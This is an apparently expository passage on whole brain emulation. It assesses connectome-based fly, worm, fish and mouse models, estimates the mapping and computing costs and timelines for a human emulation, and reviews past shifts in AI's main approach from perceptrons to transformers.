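Within days of the male connectome's publication, programmers posted videos of simulated fly brains playing games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of the shooting game Doom in which each frame stimulated sensory neurons and the program translated neural activity into button presses. Damage to the player activated two dopamine cells, which was meant to teach the fly. In another demonstration, the character Mario jumped and kept bumping into walls.

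In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find for these projects and concluded that most don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. Beat Saber is a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had been overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It made little use of what was on the screen. A system like that can do well by producing a memorised sequence of movements at the right times.

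Other projects trained a flexible neural network to turn the connectome's activity into moves, or used backpropagation to change the connectome's own connections. Mineault argues that the connectome is irrelevant in both cases. If the added network is powerful enough, it can learn to play from almost any activity that varies with the game. If training changes the connections, the result is an ordinary neural network that started with an unusual wiring pattern. Getting an intact connectome to handle the whole loop is still a research problem.

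### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In 2026 a group of neuroscientists showed that a model can move in a lifelike way without getting the biology right. They built a "digital sphinx" with the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* and the body of a fly. It walked, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

The fly's body had 148 sensors for the angles and movements of its parts, which the researchers connected at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They didn't train the worm's connections. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. Training rewarded the sphinx for copying the recorded movements of real flies, and it learned to walk very realistically.

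All the learning took place in the network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs. The worm's connectome only had to supply activity that changed in step with the body, and the researchers argue that a randomly wired network would have worked just as well. The walk is therefore not evidence of how worms or flies work.

A better test of a brain model is to change the wiring and see whether the behaviour disappears. If researchers trained any part of the model, they should retrain it with the wrong wiring, because training might compensate for the change. Shiu and colleagues' model did well on the simple version of this test, since shuffling its connections nearly always stopped the feeding response. The sphinx failed the stricter version, since its behaviour survived a connectome from the wrong animal. Eon's account of its fly doesn't mention either test.

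### The worm after forty years

Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so if a wiring diagram were enough to emulate it, someone would probably have done so long ago. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl, but signals in its model travel only from the neurons to the body.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, added sensory feedback to the simulated brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into many compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electric current through a cell's membrane. The body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid. The virtual worm follows a chemical trail towards food in a realistic zigzag. Removing its synapses or the branches of its neurons disrupts the movement.

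BAAIWorm has much more biological detail per neuron than the fly model, but a lot of that detail is estimated. Its developers could check only five cells against electrical recordings of single neurons, and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They optimised the connection strengths to make the network's activity resemble recordings of real worms. The resemblance is loose, with a typical error of about 0.28 in how strongly the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together, measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

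Another approach predicts neural activity directly, without using the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks trained on recordings from 284 worms that could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how the error fell with more data, predicting nine times as far ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even a perfect version would be a simulation in the report's sense, because its internal structure need not match the worm's connections.

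### Zebrafish and mice

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can film activity in most of the brain at once. ZAPBench, a benchmark from Google and its academic partners, uses about two hours of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it watched various visual scenes. Models receive a stretch of this activity and must predict roughly the next 30 seconds. The best models are ordinary deep learning systems. The team planned to add the same fish's connectome, which would let researchers test whether knowing the wiring improves predictions. Other models that use partial wiring diagrams can already reproduce how a fish holds its eyes steady, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

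Models of the mouse brain cover much more of it than has been mapped. In 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute and their Japanese partners ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. But the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The rest of the wiring in such a model has to be estimated from statistics, such as how often two types of neuron connect at a given distance. The Fugaku run showed that a computer can handle a model of this size, but it did not show that the model behaves like a mouse.

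The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland had relied on the same kind of reconstruction since 2005. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 the project published a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The model reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real tissue, and larger models of several brain regions followed. The project ended in 2024 without a working emulation of even a mouse brain, but other groups still use its software and data.

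Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, is more optimistic. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026) reports his argument that if a simulated fly can complete the loop from sensation to movement, the mouse becomes a question "of scale, not of kind". A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. But Mineault points out that their brains also differ in kind. Fly brains are wired very similarly from one fly to the next, and the wiring determines much of what they do. In a mammal's cortex, far more depends on what the individual animal has learned. A mouse model would need to capture how that learning changed the strengths of the synapses, whereas a fly model could approximate synapse strengths with one number.

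### Which models use deep learning's own method

Researchers fitted parameters in several of these models to data, often by gradient descent. One of the most successful is a model of how flies see motion. It covers 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. Its connections come from a connectome, and it has 734 adjustable parameters for properties the connectome doesn't show. Its developers trained it to detect motion in video. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, it then predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different images, although the training hadn't used recordings of those neurons.

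| Model | What researchers fitted | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues' fly brain | One number, the strength of a synapse | Trial and error |
| Eon's fly | Walking controllers, plus links between brain and body | Imitation training; links chosen by hand |
| Fly motion vision | 734 properties of neurons and synapses | Gradient descent |
| BAAIWorm | Connection strengths | Optimisation to match recordings |
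| Digital sphinx | The network from worm neurons to fly legs | Reinforcement learning, by gradient descent |
| Activity predictors for worms and fish | The whole network | Gradient descent |

The motion model shows that gradient descent and a connectome can work well together. The map narrows down the possible networks, and training fills in what the map leaves out. Such a model is therefore hard to count as a rival to deep learning, since it is closer to a neural network whose architecture comes from evolution instead of an engineer. Only Shiu and colleagues' model is based almost entirely on the map.

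### What a connectome leaves out

An electron microscope shows where synapses are but not how strong they are. Two synapses that look alike can pass on very different amounts of current, and neurons also differ in how easily they fire. Shiu and colleagues' model works without these details for feeding and grooming, where the number of synapses seems to be a good enough guide. There is no reason to expect that to be true of every circuit, and Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's exact firing rates even for feeding and grooming.

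Neurons also communicate by routes that the map doesn't show. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which can drift past a neuron's direct neighbours and affect more distant cells over seconds to hours. In an experiment covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, researchers stimulated neurons in a worm's head and measured the effect on others. Signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted, because much of the communication bypassed the synapses. Gap junctions, which pass current directly between cells, weren't visible in the images used to build the fly model.

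The third omission is plasticity. A connectome records one animal's synapses at the moment it died, but not the rules by which they change. Eon says its fly largely lacks learning, hunger, hormones and arousal, among other things, so the fly would respond to sugar the same way whether or not it had just eaten. To find the rules, researchers would need to watch synapses change in a living animal and then map the same brain, but data sets that combine activity and wiring from one individual are extremely rare.

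Recording activity could supply some of the missing values, but it lags behind mapping. By 2025 nobody had recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to remain for large brains. They propose measuring everything in worms, flies and fish first, and using the results to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry.

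### What the running models can do

Running models have mostly reproduced reflexes, such as starting to feed at the taste of sugar, stopping at a bitter taste, grooming a dusty antenna, detecting motion, and steering along a chemical trail. The evidence is strongest for feeding and grooming, because researchers tested the model's predictions in living flies and the model needed the real wiring to predict correctly. The walking in Eon's video and most of the game-playing depend too heavily on trained or hand-built parts to count as abilities of the mapped brain.

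None of these whole-brain models has been shown to learn a new task from experience, which real flies and even worms can do. None has shown an ability that would be useful as AI, either. Making a virtual fly stop at sugar, for example, would take only a few lines of ordinary code. So far the models have been useful to neuroscience, where they help researchers decide which experiments to run. The most encouraging result for emulation as a route to AI is that a wiring map and one fitted number were enough to predict two real behaviours. The main reason for caution is that researchers have had the worm's complete wiring diagram for four decades and have not yet built a model that does everything a worm does.

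## What emulating a human brain would cost and how long it would take

A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the mapped nervous system of the male fly. The cost of emulating a human brain depends on how much detail a working copy needs, which nobody knows yet.

### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, lists levels of detail at which a computer might copy a brain. For each level, it estimates the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed, and when a million-dollar machine would be fast enough if Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing) continued. The table leaves out some intermediate levels.

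| What the model tracks | Operations a second | Year a $1 million machine is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| Where groups of proteins are | 10³⁰ | 2063 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

These dates cover only the computers, and assume that somebody has already scanned a brain and knows how to turn the scan into a program. Even on that assumption, 2019 was too early for the second level. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, manages 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. At that price, a million dollars bought about 1/350 of the computing power needed.

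Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later tried to forecast when emulation itself would arrive. He simulated 100,000 futures, randomly varying the level of detail required, the budget, the future price of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Among the futures in which it arrived, 25% had it by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%.

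Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses. When he used a different set of historical computing prices, the median date moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the most common bottleneck changed from hardware to neuroscience. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of the futures where emulation succeeded with the first set and 32% with the second, while neuroscience's share rose from 35% to 51%.

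### The price of a map

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm in 1986, and they project a price of about $1 by 2030. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. Rodent neurons are larger and have more branches, and Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, puts their current price at about $1,000. Multiplying each price by the number of neurons gives the cost of a whole map:

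| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

Zanichelli and colleagues use budget thresholds of $1 billion for mapping a mouse brain and $100 billion for mapping a human brain. The mouse map meets its threshold at about $14 per neuron and the human map at about $1.16, so the projected price would be just low enough for both.

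That projection would require the price to fall much faster than it has in the past. The price fell from $16,500 to $100 in 39 years, halving about every five years. To fall from $100 to $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. At the old pace, the price for rodent neurons would take about 50 years to fall from $1,000 to $1.

Automatic proofreading is the main reason to expect a break. A person needs 40 hours or more to correct the tracing of a complex mouse neuron, at least 80 times as long as for a fly neuron. In 2025 Google researchers presented PATHFINDER, an AI system that rejects implausible joins between pieces of neuron. According to Schons, it raises the amount of tissue one person can check from about 800 to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

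PATHFINDER reduces proofreading time enough to make the work practical for a mouse brain but not for a human one. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading it at the new rate would take 7.4 million hours. That would cost $74 million at $10 an hour, the figure Zanichelli and colleagues give for outsourced proofreading. A human brain of 1.2 litres would take 18 billion hours, or about nine million person-years, and cost $180 billion.

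Imaging the brain is also expensive. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in ten years would require about 19,000 microscopes. At $500,000 to $10 million each, they would cost $10 billion to $190 billion, excluding staff and storage.

Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. They can also colour particular proteins to help identify types of synapse. A related method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, so a computer can match the pieces of a neuron without following it through every image. The size of the human brain is still a problem for both methods. Enlarged 24 times in each direction, it would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

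In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, and each later one tens of billions. But he expects the entire first human emulation to cost only tens of billions, which assumes that equipment will become much cheaper.

### The computers needed to run it

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate the computing cost for two kinds of model. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses grow weaker or stronger for a short time after use. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. If a computer updates each of them 10,000 times a second and every update takes eight operations, the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The neurons themselves add only about 2%. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind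 of work, so the model needs

1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 209,000 chips.

If a neuron fires about once a second, most of those updates are unnecessary, because its synapses have no signal to transmit in nearly all of the 10,000 steps. A program can instead update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. At 100 operations per spike, the synapses then need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The neurons still need continuous updating, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Running both would take only about 5,000 chips.

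Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to store every synapse whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them requires 34,000 chips. Rounding the stored numbers and leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce the number of chips to between 10,000 and 20,000. Storing the extra information needed for long-term learning could raise it again, to 40,000 or more. Schons's estimate is 20,000.

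Some of the inputs are uncertain. The figure of 170 trillion synapses means about 2,000 per neuron, but Schons also makes a comparison that implies 3,000 to 6,000, which would require up to three times as much memory. Five compartments per neuron may also be too few, and with 500, the neurons alone would need about 450,000 H100s. Newer chips help with memory, since some hold 288 gigabytes.

The largest attempt so far suggests that real machines will do worse than this arithmetic predicts. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours, much of which the chips spent waiting for messages from each other.

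### Hanson's argument, and the rules of learning

The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the Oxford workshop, has long argued that people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. A programmer can run an old program on a new computer by imitating the old processor, without reading the program. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that emulating a brain similarly requires only a complete description of its parts and the local rules by which they change over time, not a theory of intelligence.

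This is a good reason to take emulation seriously, and the fly model gives it some support, because it predicted feeding behaviour without any account of what each circuit was for. But neuroscientists have no equivalent of a processor's manual, which lists everything the processor can do. They have to discover a neuron's rules by experiment, and the rules for slow changes are much harder to find than the rules for spikes.

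Spikes last milliseconds, and researchers have had good equations for them since the 1950s. Simple models also fit the changes that make a synapse weaker or stronger for a few seconds. Lasting memories depend on changes over hours and days. One common rule for these depends on the time t between two spikes, one in the neuron that sends a signal and one in the neuron that receives it. The synapse's strength changes by

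+A·e^(−t/τ) if the sender fires first, or −B·e^(−t/τ) if the receiver does.

A and B are the largest possible changes, and τ is typically tens of milliseconds. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the largest change and a gap of 60 milliseconds only 5%. The rule makes sense because a sender that fires just before the receiver may have helped to cause the receiver's spike. Real synapses don't follow it exactly, because the change also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether their spikes come in bursts.

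Better rules require data that are very hard to collect. Lasting changes involve long chains of chemical reactions inside living synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track these reactions in enough detail over hours or days. A connectome can't provide these data because it records a dead brain at a single moment. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but these may not learn the way neurons in an animal do.

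Small mistakes also add up. If a slightly wrong rule made every synapse 0.1% stronger each hour, and no other process corrected it, all of them would double in strength within a month. Real brains have processes that keep activity stable, and an emulation would have to reproduce those too. A model might therefore pass a one-minute test and fail after a few weeks.

Both of Zanichelli and colleagues' computing scenarios avoid the problem by leaving out long-term learning. An emulation with fixed synapses could perhaps follow a conversation, since ongoing activity and short-lived changes hold information for a while, but it would not remember the conversation the next day. It could use the skills the original person had when scanned but never learn the details of a new project.

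The published budgets mostly leave this problem out too. Schons puts the cost of a faithful insect emulation, including the growth and loss of synapses, at $100 million. In his itemised budget, however, he puts a question mark instead of a price beside the extra experiments on that growth and loss and on the brain's chemical signalling systems. If nobody can price the learning rules of an insect, the totals for mice and humans should be read as minimums.

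### Dates for emulation and for advanced AI

Schons expects a faithful emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years of late 2025. His dates for larger brains assume that this succeeds and that funding is generous.

| Forecast | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic | Mid-2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
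| Sandberg, median in 2014 | – | 2064, if ever |

Optimistic timelines in this field deserve some suspicion. Markram's 2009 ten-year forecast "traveled around the world", according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, but it proved wrong. Schons is far more careful and says the costs could easily be ten times higher than his estimates.

Forecasts for advanced AI are much earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its November 2026 "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who until recently expected slower progress, now expects AI to match those researchers within a couple of years. In a debate that Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil, a researcher more sceptical of fast progress,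 gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Even that is several years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

### How much AI could speed up the work

Optimists can reply that AI at that level would also speed up brain emulation. Today's AI already traces neurons, and more advanced AI could write simulation software, design experiments and search for learning rules that fit the data. Schons accepts that AI will help enormously with parts of the work but doubts it will speed up everything. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require people or machines to handle living or preserved tissue.

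Suppose a project would take 20 years, with 12 years of analysis and programming and eight years of laboratory work. If AI made the analysis and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take just over eight years. Laboratories could shorten the remaining work by running more experiments side by side, and robots might help. But preparing a piece of tissue for expansion microscopy takes four or five days, and checking whether an emulated mouse remembers something after a month requires waiting a month to test a real mouse for comparison.

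More money would help as well. Basic neuroscience receives about $0.5 billion a year worldwide, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Progress has been slow partly because the effort is so small. If governments or AI companies spent tens of billions a year, emulation might arrive even before Schons's optimistic date.

However, none of this would make emulation the first route to human-level AI. If emulation arrives early because AI systems have taken over most of the scientific work, deep learning will already have reached that level. Emulation could still come first if deep learning stalled well short of human level, but emulation researchers would then lack their best source of help.

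### One emulated person beside a frontier model

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many people. It would not have any one person's memories or personality, and it might also lack professional skills, since people acquire those through experience. Copying a particular expert would be a further step.

If researchers emulated an excellent engineer's brain, with working learning rules, the emulation would do one engineer's work at normal speed. It would probably still need sleep, which helps a brain store memories. Running it would take about 20,000 H100s, which would cost $40,000 an hour at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. That is 200 times the cost of an engineer who charges $200 an hour.

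At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the same $40,000 would buy four billion tokens, or about three billion words, from a frontier model. The model's training would also cover far more mathematics, medicine and law than any engineer knows. The emulation would do better at work where success is hard to define, or that requires learning an organisation's habits over several months, because frontier models are still weak there. But the original engineer has the same strengths, so an emulation at normal speed would offer little that an employer couldn't get by hiring a person.

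Copying would change the economics of emulation more than anything else. Training an engineer takes more than 20 years, while copying an emulated one would take only as long as moving the data. A company could make a hundred copies for one urgent project. But the copies would all begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, and each would need its own 20,000 H100 chips. Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI built in 2024, could run only five. Frontier models are just as easy to copy and much smaller. If one running model occupied 16 chips, the chips for a single emulation could run 1,250 of them.

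Running the emulation faster would be harder than copying it. Simulations usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the chips have to exchange messages between steps. At ten times the speed of a biological brain, they would have 10 microseconds for each step, including the messages. At a hundred times, they would have one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross a fast network. Buying more chips doesn't solve this, because it increases the number of messages. Running at ten times the speed of a biological brain would still be valuable, since it would fit a year of thought into about five weeks, but the Fudan simulation would have to become 1,200 times faster to reach that speed.

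Chips designed to imitate neurons might do better. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it does most of its computing only when spikes arrive. About 1,300 such systems would have as many synapses as a human brain, though their neurons are much simpler than five-compartment neurons.

Ordinary computers will also improve. El Capitan's fast memory could hold two emulations of the kind described above. The memory of leading supercomputers grew about 540-fold between 2004 and 2024, and if it does so again, a leading machine of the mid-2040s could hold about a thousand. In some of the futures Sandberg imagined, neuroscience was the last problem to be solved, and computing had become extremely cheap by then. A million dollars could sometimes run billions of emulated people in those futures as soon as the first one worked, although he was unsure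 how seriously to take such cases. The same cheap computers would also run the frontier models of that time, so emulations would become more competitive only if people could still do something that those models could not.

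## How AI changed its main approach before

Deep learning was out of fashion for most of its history, so its lead in 2026 does not guarantee that it will stay ahead. AI has changed its main approach several times since the 1950s. For each change, it helps to know what was failing, how long the winning method had existed, what new data or hardware it needed, how fast researchers switched to it, and which parts of the old approach survived.

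### The retreat from neural networks

Neural networks are older than the term "artificial intelligence". Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, more than ten years before John McCarthy coined the term. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes McCarthy admitting that he chose it partly to get away from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting machines, which then included neural networks.

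The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell University from 1957 with money from the US Navy. The hardware version had 400 light sensors, and electric motors turned its dials to change the weights. It had only one layer of adjustable weights, which ruled out some very simple tasks. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on. But no weights make it fire when exactly one input is on, a rule called "exclusive or", because that would require all of the following:

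- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that either input is enough by itself
- t ≥ 0, so that the unit stays silent when both inputs are off
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that it stays silent when both are on

If each weight is greater than t, and t is not negative, their sum must be greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The new unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels their effect on the output.

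In 1961, researchers still had no reliable way to train a neural network with more than one layer. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and a unit whose output jumps from 0 to 1 doesn't provide one. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved. Bernard Widrow, who led a group at Stanford University, told him that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Widrow turned to other work around 1965. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up in 1966, when its funding ran out, and hired a former student of MIT's Marvin Minsky to help it switch to symbolic AI.

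### How much "Perceptrons" mattered

In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published "Perceptrons", a book of proofs about what single-layer networks can and cannot compute. People often credit it with ending the first period of neural network research. Minsky himself said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book put a stop to them.

The dates don't fit that story well. Both Stanford groups had left the field about three years before the book came out. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding for the Navy, told Olazaran that well before 1969 Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger grants. The Navy's research office could offer about $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer millions but backed symbolic AI. Rosenblatt was planning a perceptron that would see,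 hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* made it harder for researchers to return to neural networks. Its proofs covered networks with one layer, and Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic judgement about deeper ones, but many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Olazaran calls it the "last push" in a dispute that symbolic AI was already winning through money, institutions and its close ties to digital computers. He argues that the proofs did not make it logically necessary to abandon the whole field. That is true, but his interviews also support a more technical explanation, because separate groups with different machines all got stuck on training several layers. The shortage of money helps explain why so few people kept looking for a solution.

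Symbolic AI became the field's main approach about ten years after it began, counting from a 1956 program by Newell and Simon that proved theorems in logic. It benefited from the rapid improvement of digital computers, while the early neural machines stored their weights in analogue parts. Part of the neural network approach survived outside AI, where engineers used Widrow's learning rule in antennas, modems and devices that remove echoes from telephone lines. Widrow described one of these devices as effectively a neural network with one neuron.

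### The fall of expert systems

Expert systems failed commercially before any rival could do their job better. Demand fell as companies discovered how much work it took to keep thousands of rules up to date. Suppliers also tended to sell the software with Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for the programming language AI researchers preferred, just as ordinary personal computers were becoming cheap and fast. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) studies the companies involved, including the Lisp machine makers Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. According to Cardon and colleagues, the market collapsed suddenly, and by the early 1990s the term "symbolic AI" had almost disappeared from research.

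Historians disagree about whether there was an "AI winter" in the 1970s. Cardon and colleagues describe a first winter early in the decade, when several famous projects lost their funding. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that this winter never happened, because the research community grew steadily throughout the decade, and that the real one began in the late 1980s. Both accounts could be right about their evidence, since a field can grow while its best-known projects lose funding.

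Much of the old approach survived under other names. Companies still use rule engines, and researchers kept improving planners and logic solvers.

The collapse shows that an approach can lose its position before there is a replacement. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert systems boom with the current boom in language models and points out that commercial busts also affect research funding and the choice of research topics. Deep learning could therefore similarly lose money and interest even if no alternative has matched it, and symbolic AI would not necessarily benefit.

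### Statistics in speech and translation

Neural networks did not at first drive AI's move towards probability, according to Communications of the ACM. Much of it began at IBM, where Frederick Jelinek's group worked on speech recognition from the 1970s. Earlier systems had relied heavily on rules about sounds and grammar, which coped badly with the variety of real speech. Jelinek's group instead used recordings to estimate how likely each sequence of words was to produce a given set of sounds.

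IBM later applied the same idea to translation. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write the English sentence e, which the program estimates from English text. The second is the probability that a translator would turn e into the French sentence f, which it estimates from translated pairs. For the French sentence "J'ai faim", the second factor might be 0.3 for the literal "I have hunger" and only 0.1 for "I am hungry". But if "I am hungry" is a thousand times as common in English, the product of its two factors is more than 300 times as large, so the program chooses it without needing a hand-written rule about French expressions for hunger.

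The method needed a large collection of translations, and Canada's parliament had one because it publishes its debates in English and French. By 1993 IBM was training on about 1.8 million sentence pairs. The switch to statistical methods was slow. They had taken over speech recognition by the late 1980s, more than ten years after the first statistical speech recognisers, but Google Translate did not adopt them until about 2006. Speech recognisers also kept using pronunciation dictionaries written by hand.

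A French researcher who had worked on speech, handwriting and text told Cardon and colleagues that each time, people built their knowledge of the subject into a system, and then a data-driven method displaced it. Sutton describes the same pattern in "The Bitter Lesson", though both accounts come from people on the winning side.

### ImageNet and the return of neural networks

The problem that had stopped Widrow had a good solution by 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. The method works as long as each unit's output changes smoothly with its input. Yann LeCun soon used it to read handwritten postcodes, and banks used similar networks to read cheques.

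Even so, neural networks went out of fashion again. Support vector machines, a learning method from 1992, did very well on small data sets and had better mathematical guarantees. The error minimized in training one has a single lowest point, whereas a network's error has many low points, and gradient descent may end up in a poor one. Cardon and colleagues report that conferences rejected neural network papers for years. One researcher recalled that when LeCun visited his laboratory, nobody there wanted to have lunch with him. LeCun attributed his modest results to a lack of data.

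He turned out to be right. His postcode experiments used 9,298 digits, while ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first published in 2009, grew to 14 million pictures. Also in 2009, another team showed that graphics chips, developed mainly for video games, could train networks up to 70 times as fast as ordinary processors.

The annual ImageNet contest used 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories for training, and a system got five guesses per picture. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network with 60 million parameters, which they had trained for about a week on two graphics cards. It missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best of the older methods. Other older methods were less than a percentage point behind the best one.

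When the team presented its results at a conference, some experts there found them hard to accept. One of them told Cardon and colleagues that about ten years of careful work had more or less been thrown away. He also remembered LeCun saying that the network was exactly the same as those of the 1980s. That was an exaggeration, since the 2012 network included some useful new techniques, but the basic method was over 25 years old. Most entries in the next year's contest used deep networks, and by 2015 the winner's error rate was below 4%. Vision researchers kept their benchmarks and labelled pictures but abandoned most of their hand-designed detectors for edges and corners.

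### Transformers and language models

The next change happened within deep learning. The leading language systems of the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They tended to lose information from early in a long text. They also made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once, because each step had to wait for the one before. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which can process every word of a training text at the same time. Within about three years it was standard in language research.

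In 2020, GPT-3 showed that one large transformer could attempt many tasks from a few examples in its input, so researchers no longer needed to train a separate network for each. This greatly changed how they worked, but they kept nearly all the underlying methods, including backpropagation and gradient descent, and still used graphics chips.

The table shows roughly how long each winning method had to wait.

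| Winning method | First working system | Main approach by | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | 1956 | Mid-1960s | 10 |
| Statistical speech recognition | Mid-1970s | Late 1980s | 12 |
| Statistical translation | 1990 | 2006 | 16 |
| Networks trained by backpropagation | 1986 | 2013 | 27 |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |

Four of the five had existed for at least ten years, so the leading approach of the 2030s may already exist as a minor research topic. That gives supporters of symbolic AI some hope, but most unfashionable ideas stay unfashionable. Neural networks recovered because they improved as data and computing power grew, and Cyc did not improve in the same way.

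### What the citation data show

Cardon and colleagues collected 106,278 papers that mention neural networks or related terms and 65,522 that mention symbolic AI, then compared how many papers from each group were cited over time. Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led again from the mid-1990s.

That last date is surprising, because the researchers they interviewed described 1995 to 2007 as a terrible period for neural networks. The likely explanation is that the data cover all the sciences. Chemists and engineers may have been using small neural networks while the main AI conferences were rejecting papers about them.

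The search terms also leave out support vector machines and the statistical models used in speech recognition. The graph therefore shows a direct return from symbolic AI to neural networks, although other statistical methods led much of the field in between. Counting changes of approach from this graph gives a lower total than tracking the methods that won contests.

### The hardware lottery

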